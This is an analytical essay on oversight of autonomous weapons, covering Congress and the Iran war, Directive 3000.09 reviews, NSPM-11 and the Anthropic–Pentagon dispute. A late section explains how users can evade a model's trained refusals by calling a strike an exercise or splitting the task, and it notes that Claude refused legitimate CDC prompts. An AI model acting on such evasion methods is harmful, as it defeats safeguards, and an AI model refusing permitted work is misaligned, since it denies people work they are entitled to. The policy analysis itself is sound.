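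Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, which would have the force of law, but the president can veto it. Trump vetoed such resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president who starts a war alone can usually continue it with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

Later attempts did not get as far as the June resolution. On 24 September the Senate voted 50 to 49 against another measure that the House had passed. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, reported that the advocacy group NIAC Action sued the same day, asking a federal court to declare the war illegal. Judges have generally refused to hear such cases, but Anderson explains that some left open the possibility of acting if a president clearly defied Congress. The June resolution helps the argument that the president has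 done so, but the Senate's later votes make it less clear what Congress wants.

On 3 November, eight months into the war, the Republicans suffered sweeping defeats in the midterm elections, which The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* linked largely to frustration with the war. On 19 November the Senate still rejected a third House-passed resolution, by 48 votes to 51. Three Republicans voted for it and one Democrat against, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

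The Democrats will control both chambers in 2027. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects that they will still need some Republican votes and a bill that gives them leverage over the president. A spending bill is the obvious candidate, since a president needs money to fight. Congress forced Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off the funds.

The law may have had a smaller effect, which was to change how the administration fought. Anderson observed in May that Trump, like earlier presidents, was adjusting the pace and scope of operations so he could claim to be complying with the law. Those adjustments meet a minimal test of constraint, but they did not end the war.

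This episode supports the sceptics' view that oversight of weapons does not extend to the decision to fight, and it shows that oversight of war itself can fail. It gives less support to the idea that oversight of war fails because soldiers are safer. Americans were dying and the war was unpopular, yet most Republican senators supported the president. Party loyalty and the veto explain the outcome better than the choice of weapons does.

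### Secrecy and opaque software

Congress at least knew that the country was at war with Iran. It may know much less about a small or covert campaign. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two barriers to democratic control in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Governments keep much of their national security work secret, so the public and most legislators cannot examine it. AI adds a second barrier, because even the officials who use a system may be unable to explain how it reached a result. A legislator with a security clearance can have access to the secret work and still be unable to judge the software.

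Drone warfare already shows how the first barrier works. An American drone killed the Taliban leader Nek Mohammed and two boys in Pakistan in 2004, and Pakistan's government initially claimed responsibility. The War Powers Resolution gives Congress limited help because the president's second report isn't due until the 60 days are over.

Autonomous weapons could make the second barrier matter more. Under Koh's test, legislators have to judge how limited an operation is and how likely it is to escalate. If software chooses the targets, those judgments depend partly on how the software will behave, and Congress would have to rely on the administration's account of that behavior. Deeks's argument is therefore strongest for limited campaigns that few people are watching. It explains little about Iran, where legislators knew enough to object but lacked the votes to win.

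### When an unmanned aircraft is lost

Unmanned weapons can also make it easier not to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites and then called them off. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under much more pressure to retaliate.

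The case is only one leader's explanation of one decision. An Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby, which suggests that Iran was more willing to attack a drone. Countries may therefore be more willing to send drones into danger and to shoot them down, but less inclined to escalate when they lose one. CNAS, an American think tank, asked 259 Americans separately about deploying aircraft to a potentially hostile area, shooting down an adversary's aircraft, and escalating after losing one's own. Their attitudes differed significantly depending on whether the aircraft were drones or had crews. The respondents were volunteers from an online marketplace and did not represent the whole population. No one has shown whether the calmer response to losses outweighs the greater willingness to take risks.

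### Small strikes and large wars

The danger to soldiers is only one of the harms of war, and governments have often accepted it. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite years of very heavy losses. Unmanned weapons also don't prevent other harms. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said the midterm results reflected anger about the war with Iran and about higher food and fuel prices. Autonomous weapons would not have kept those prices down.

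There is good evidence that unmanned weapons lower the threshold for limited strikes, but only weak evidence that they do so for large wars. The evidence on limited strikes is the growth of drone campaigns and a legal argument that depends on nobody being able to shoot back. Autonomous weapons would probably expand the campaigns, by removing the need for an operator for each aircraft, and widen the use of the legal argument, by keeping more of the attacker's forces out of reach. There is no good evidence that unmanned weapons have caused a major war.

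The sceptics are right that a supervisor or a weapons lawyer cannot stop a government from going to war. But if a fleet of autonomous weapons makes limited attacks easier to start, the officials and legislators who decide whether to buy it also influence how often later presidents use force.

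## Can buying rules, testing and legal review keep a weapon out of the field?

Even after Congress has funded an autonomous weapon, an armed service needs permission to develop and field it. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive sets conditions, and senior officials decide whether a weapon meets them. Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive, as calling the 2023 version "not a major policy change". He added that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

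### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can block the weapon. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

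A working group supports them. Its members come from the under secretaries' staffs, the Joint Staff, and the Pentagon's legal, AI and operational test offices. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so nobody from outside the government takes part.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the service bought it. A prototype therefore needs the second approval if a unit takes it to war, but not if it is used only in exercises. The first approval is based mostly on designs and plans, and the second on evidence.

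| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its procedures and its training allow this |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises the chance and the consequences of failure | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
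| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

At the first stage the officials also check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area that its commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. The way it selects targets must take account of the risk to people and things that are not targets.

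Much depends on how the officials interpret these conditions. "Appropriate" human judgment has no fixed meaning, and the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Trabucco's imaginary Reaper, which fired when its operator did not answer in time, would need both approvals. The rule about stopping would not exclude it, because the drone could finish its attack within the permitted time and area even if the operator never answered. The officials could still refuse it if they thought fourteen seconds left the operator too little time for judgment.

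### Exemptions and waivers

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines, so a sea mine like the CAPTOR would not need a senior review. Four kinds of weapon that the directive does cover are also exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment, such as missiles and drones, as their targets;
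- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx falls under the second exemption when it defends its own ship. An exempt weapon must still pass ordinary testing and legal review, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies. Commanders need the senior approval before they use or modify the weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

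The first exemption partly settles the status of drones such as the Altius, whose class can change with their settings. If a drone has an autonomous mode that the service intends to use, it needs the senior review even if it will usually fly in a semi-autonomous mode. A service that wanted to avoid the review could say it did not intend to use the autonomous mode. The main safeguard would then be the rule on later changes, which depends on commanders applying it to themselves.

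The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries asks. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate requirements for the services to test their weapons and hold legal reviews. A service with a waiver should therefore still do both, but the three senior officials don't have to examine the results first.

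### Legal review and changing software

Outside the United States, the most widely shared check is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state decides how to carry out the review and need not publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but published counts have usually found about 20 or fewer with a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without announcing it. The United States has not joined the protocol but has required legal reviews under its own policy since the 1970s.

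Some weapons fail a legal review under any conditions, because a treaty bans them or because they cannot be aimed at a military target. An autonomous weapon is harder to judge because its lawfulness can depend on where it is used. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a building site. The lawyers therefore need test results from the kind of place where the force will use the weapon, and they may approve it only under conditions like the ones Wood proposes. These conditions can constrain a force without keeping the weapon out of the field, but only if they reach the commanders who choose the area and the time.

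Software makes it harder to keep a weapon's legal review up to date. Lawyers assess the weapon as it exists on a particular date. The manufacturer may then update it or retrain the software that recognises targets, and a weapon that learns in the field may change without an engineer deciding to change it. Unchanged software can also become less reliable, for instance if the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles in a way the designers did not expect.

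Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. After the first operational tests, engineers must also check that further changes have not damaged critical safety features, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and the service that owns the weapon is responsible for resubmitting it. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs a review only when a service asks for that advice.

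The requirement that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly is a sensible safety measure because it lets them correct bad behaviour. But it also adds to the difficulty, because an approved weapon may soon be running software that no senior official has considered. Reviewing every change would slow the corrections as well as the new features.

### Certification instead of live control

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in 2019, before Heller took up the idea. She argued that people are poor last-second supervisors of fast weapons, because they need time to notice a problem and react, and stress makes their judgment worse. She wanted people instead to decide at the strategic level which targets are legitimate, and to certify through rigorous testing that the weapon attacks those targets at least as reliably as people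 would. This is a demanding standard, as she regarded image recognition based on machine learning as unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, which are common in war.

Unlike a supervisor's button, certification can keep a bad weapon from reaching a supervisor, but it requires a great deal of evidence. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks a wrong target in fewer than one of every 1,000 engagements. Even if the weapon makes no mistakes, they need about 3,000 independent trials, because a weapon with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of completing that many without an error (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A single mistake would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

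The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Nobody can stage thousands of realistic battles, so testers rely heavily on simulation. They then have to show that the simulation resembles a battlefield where an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. Cummings's argument is strong for fixed targets in simple surroundings and much weaker for moving targets in a town.

Certification also depends on the certifier's independence. Civil aviation regulators do not build or fly the aircraft they judge, whereas the Pentagon judges weapons it intends to use. Its nearest equivalent to an independent regulator is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates the results. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget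 request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The cut would weaken certification while the department planned to buy more weapons that need it. Testing would continue, because the services do much of it themselves, but fewer people would be available to challenge the services' conclusions.

### What Congress is told

The Pentagon has not published how many autonomous weapons the senior review has approved, refused or sent back for changes. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system". It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, because an enemy could exploit them, but a count of approvals and refusals would reveal much less.

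Congress has since required more information for its defence committees, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes three of these requirements. The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, including the reasons for the change. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary of defense to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver.

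U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires a waiver notice to give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The provision also adds legal reviews to the subjects of the annual reports.

These duties make it harder for officials to bypass the review without Congress noticing. But the committees cannot veto a waiver, and they may not be notified until a month after a commander has begun using the weapon. Legislators who object would have to hold a hearing, cut funding or change the law. The Iran war shows how difficult the last two can be when a president's party supports him. However, a weapons programme needs new money every year, so Congress can drop one without a two-thirds vote.

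### The push for speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that prioritized speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote the phrase "speed wins" and a statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Neither statement removes a step from the senior review, but both show officials that their superiors consider delay the worse mistake, and an official who blocks a weapon has to justify the delay to those superiors. Hegseth also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

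President Trump went further on 5 June in the White House's national security memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also called for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A person could meet that definition by reviewing the results after an attack and changing the software before the next one.

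The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 in line with this policy. It does not mention the directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the secretary is neither required to keep it nor told to drop it. The memorandum also ordered a review of the directive every year after the update. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the testing rules in step with the technology, but they would also give officials a yearly opportunity to loosen a rule that had become inconvenient.

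The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the update, and the 2023 text remained the latest public version. The department could have issued it without an announcement, although it would have had to brief the defence committees. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the policy may never become public.

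Senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared, warning that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host American bases (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then restrict the bases or close their airspace. An adversary who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack.

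Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases that follow from targeting software's recommendations. He also asked whether the department had studied adversaries' plans to exploit accidents, and whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were in or passing through their territory. Another question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation for such weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A senator can publicise such questions but cannot compel the secretary to change the directive by letter.

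### The Senate's draft and the new command

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and let people intervene or end an attack. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

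The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Substantial parts came from another bill, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

Putting the review into law would matter more than any single technical requirement, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but would need Congress to repeal a statute. This would partly answer the self-restraint argument, since the people who wanted to lift the restraint would no longer control it. The requirement for a way to intervene could also affect weapons like the Harpy, which hunt without supervision, but that would depend on whether the final wording required a working link to the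 operator throughout the flight.

The House committee's bill was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon, but it was broader in that it would have the Pentagon write or revise rules for AI that recommends targets or plans operations, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". He says planning staffs include people with many kinds of expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. The Pentagon used such software heavily to plan strikes on Iran.

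A vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from its own draft and the House bill. The House text of the same date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the operational test office and on an alternative route for testing some programmes. The act was still a bill on that date, so the Senate's rules for autonomous weapons were not yet binding.

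Meanwhile the Pentagon was reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon also wants the command to have its own powers to buy equipment. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

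The Senate's draft would create a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its commander would be the main operational test authority for them, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. People who work with drones every day may well design better tests than a distant office, but they would also be testing weapons that their command was created to get adopted quickly. The draft still makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, so the proposed cut to that office matters.

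### Has a review stopped a weapon?

The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is not publicly known to have refused any autonomous weapon. Given the secrecy, this is weak evidence that it never has. A service may also withdraw a proposal before the officials vote, or design a weapon with an operator in control so that it qualifies for an exemption. An undisclosed refusal, a withdrawal or such a design change would each be a real constraint. If the congressional committees published even a summary of the annual reports they receive, it could show whether any of these happen.

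Operational testing has a clearer record. Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983. Two years later Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun whose radar and computer identified and ranked targets for the crew. Realistic tests had shown that it was little better than the weapons the Army already had. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. One part of the state stopped another from getting a weapon it wanted, which is evidence against the self-restraint argument.

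But the Sergeant York was stopped because it did not work well enough. Testing can stop weapons that perform poorly, but not a reliable weapon that a government intends to use badly, so this case does not weaken the obedience argument. Legal reviewers can also reject a weapon that works exactly as the government wants, but they cannot stop the government from going to war.

Hegseth's officials think delay is the larger danger. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force says it will not put up with slow procedures while the threat develops quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A further memo in November aimed to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This argument deserves to be taken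 seriously because, if an enemy is attacking a base with drones every night, soldiers may die while a working interceptor waits for approval. A review limited to the interceptor's risks would leave out those deaths.

But the need for counter-drone defence is a poor reason to weaken the senior review. A supervised gun that protects an occupied base from drones is already exempt, and a commander who urgently needs a weapon that is not exempt can seek a waiver. Much of the delay must come from elsewhere, such as ordinary purchasing rules. The case for speed is stronger for weapons that the exemptions do not cover, such as one that protects soldiers moving on foot or one that hunts drone crews behind enemy lines. However, a weapon that hunts drone crews would attack people, and mistaken identification does the most harm in such attacks.

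Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and its former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for planning missions and targets needs at least congressional oversight, but that the hard part will be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A rule that links each permission to test results would handle this better than a fixed deadline for rewriting the whole directive, though it would require a test office with enough staff to produce the results.

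Haste can also kill a country's own troops. American Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a supervised Patriot battery defending a base would probably fall under the exemptions today. Gallego's letter appeals to the same military self-interest, which gives even a government that dislikes outside restraint a reason to test its weapons properly. That self-interest probably protects soldiers, allies and civilians living near American bases. Civilians in an enemy country also benefit when the tests make a weapon more accurate, but the attacker seldom loses a base or an aircraft by killing them, so the Pentagon has less reason of its own to delay a weapon for their sake.

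## Can the company that supplies the AI set limits?

Everyone in the Pentagon's senior review works for the government that wants the weapon. A company that supplies AI to the military is outside the chain of command and can refuse to sell. If it could also limit how a force used its product, the overseer and the user would be different parties, which would count against the self-restraint argument. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested whether a supplier has that power.

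### From negotiation to exclusion

Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute between Anthropic and the government in her ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), one of the two lawsuits that followed. Anthropic's terms for military work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first, officials did not treat those terms as a security risk. They gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

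That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon by email on 15 January that the company had based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting between the two sides on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions.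 The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

Anthropic published its refusal on 26 February and gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where the law did not yet prohibit it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take people out of the loop entirely, on the grounds that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital, and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

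On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

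### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The statute before Judge Lin in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On 27 August she held that Anthropic did not meet this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for publicly criticising official policy. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

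The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it did not want judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

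The judges disagreed about whether the second statute requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

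Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Until it does, the September ruling stands, and the military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon appeals to democracy, arguing that voters elected the president and Congress but not Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. People who welcomed Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that withheld its software from the defence of an ally.

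Michael also raised a practical objection, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Lin described this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that the company had sought a larger role in operations. Even so, an officer facing incoming missiles should not have to call a supplier for permission, and the Pentagon was right to reject such an arrangement.

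Thayer (2026) supports the government but accepts that a company may criticise it and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank whose fellow filed a brief for the Pentagon, Thayer objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Lin, in turn, accepts that the Pentagon may take its business elsewhere. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the public argument suggested, and concerns whether a company may sell its product with conditions and what the government may do to a company that insists on them.

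Anthropic's side of the argument depends on expertise. The company trains Claude and studies how it goes wrong, and declining to vouch for some uses is no more making military policy than a manufacturer's refusal to guarantee a part above a certain temperature. In Heller's and Cummings's terms, Anthropic declined to certify its product for one use. Two of the judges who ruled against it shared some of its doubts about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They meant this as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of an unsupervised weapon.

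A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" also gets less protection than the word "lawful" suggests, because the Pentagon can change some of the limits by rewriting Directive 3000.09 on its own. The law of war still applies, but the Pentagon's own lawyers usually interpret it.

One weakness of Anthropic's objection to weapons is that it is temporary. The company's stated reason for refusing disappears once models are reliable enough, and somebody has to decide when they are. An independent tester would be a better judge than Anthropic, which wants to sell the models, or the Pentagon, which wants to use them in weapons.

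### How a supplier could enforce a limit

The simplest way for a supplier to set limits is by contract. The contract lists the forbidden uses, and the supplier can sue or stop supplying the AI if the customer breaks the terms. But the supplier first has to learn of the breach. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it supplied the model through partner platforms. Military secrecy makes breaches even harder to detect, and a lawsuit over a strike would begin long after the strike.

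A supplier has more power if the model runs on the supplier's own servers, where it can record requests, block some of them and cut off a customer. Running the model there can also keep it out of certain weapons, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a distant data centre. Claude did not run this way on Pentagon systems. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. The military version of Claude had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

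Even a supplier with full control of the servers might miss a forbidden use. A request to find the vehicles in a set of photographs looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to software that assigns targets to drones. A model in a data centre could also choose targets for a whole fleet without running on a weapon.

The remaining method is to train the model to refuse certain tasks, a restriction that applies wherever the model runs. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

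Training also fails to prevent some uses that the model should refuse, because the model relies on its users' descriptions of the task. They can describe a strike as an exercise, or divide the task into parts that look harmless. A customer that holds a copy of the model's parameters may be able to retrain it. Anthropic also could not tighten the restrictions after delivery without the Pentagon's approval. It would have to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon would test before approving, so officials who disliked the new model's refusals could reject it.

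These weaknesses leave suppliers in an awkward position. A supplier is easy to ignore if it can't enforce its limits, but the power to enforce them makes it look more like the threat the Pentagon described. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government could not show how Anthropic could do this, which helped the company in Lin's court. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

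### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

The memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June turned this suspicion of suppliers into general policy. The White House told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

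Another clause requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. The agencies may end a contract "for convenience", which normally means paying for the work done so far, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken its obligations and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement. They may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's assistants.

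The clauses clearly cover a remote shut-off switch. They probably also cover a model that refuses military tasks, if officials regard a refusal as preventing use. It is less clear whether they cover a written promise not to use a model in autonomous weapons, because a promise alone gives the supplier no technical means of preventing use. The clauses require a repeated pattern, which suggests that one disagreement should not be enough to end a contract. But officials will interpret the clauses first, and few companies will want to challenge that interpretation in court.

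The memorandum reduces the effect of a company's refusal to sell, though it does not force the company to sell. It directs agencies to use several vendors and to adapt open-source models, which they can run without a supplier's continuing consent. This makes military sense, because a force that relies on one company is vulnerable if that company fails. It also means that one company's objections need not delay a programme for long.

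### Did the refusal change a weapon?

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its safety systems in place. It also said the contract ruled out using them to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because it goes no further than existing rules. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The cloud-only restriction would still be an obstacle to putting a model inside a drone, as long as the Pentagon accepted that restriction. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" earlier that month.

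No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal cancelled, delayed or altered any weapon. The company said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of its models. If that is right, the limits had not yet prevented anything the Pentagon was trying to do. The refusal did mean that the Pentagon had to start replacing a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", but this affected every use of Claude, including uses Anthropic did not object to.

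Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had a similar result. Maven was then a Pentagon effort to use AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. In June, the protest led Google to announce that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the Pentagon kept the project and turned to other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and Maven grew into the targeting system that commanders use today. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by that December its Gemini model was available on the Pentagon's AI platform.

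In both cases the refusal led to a new supplier but, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, did not change the weapons. Suppliers would have more influence if several leading ones refused the same use together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities. The government's response makes a joint refusal less likely. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

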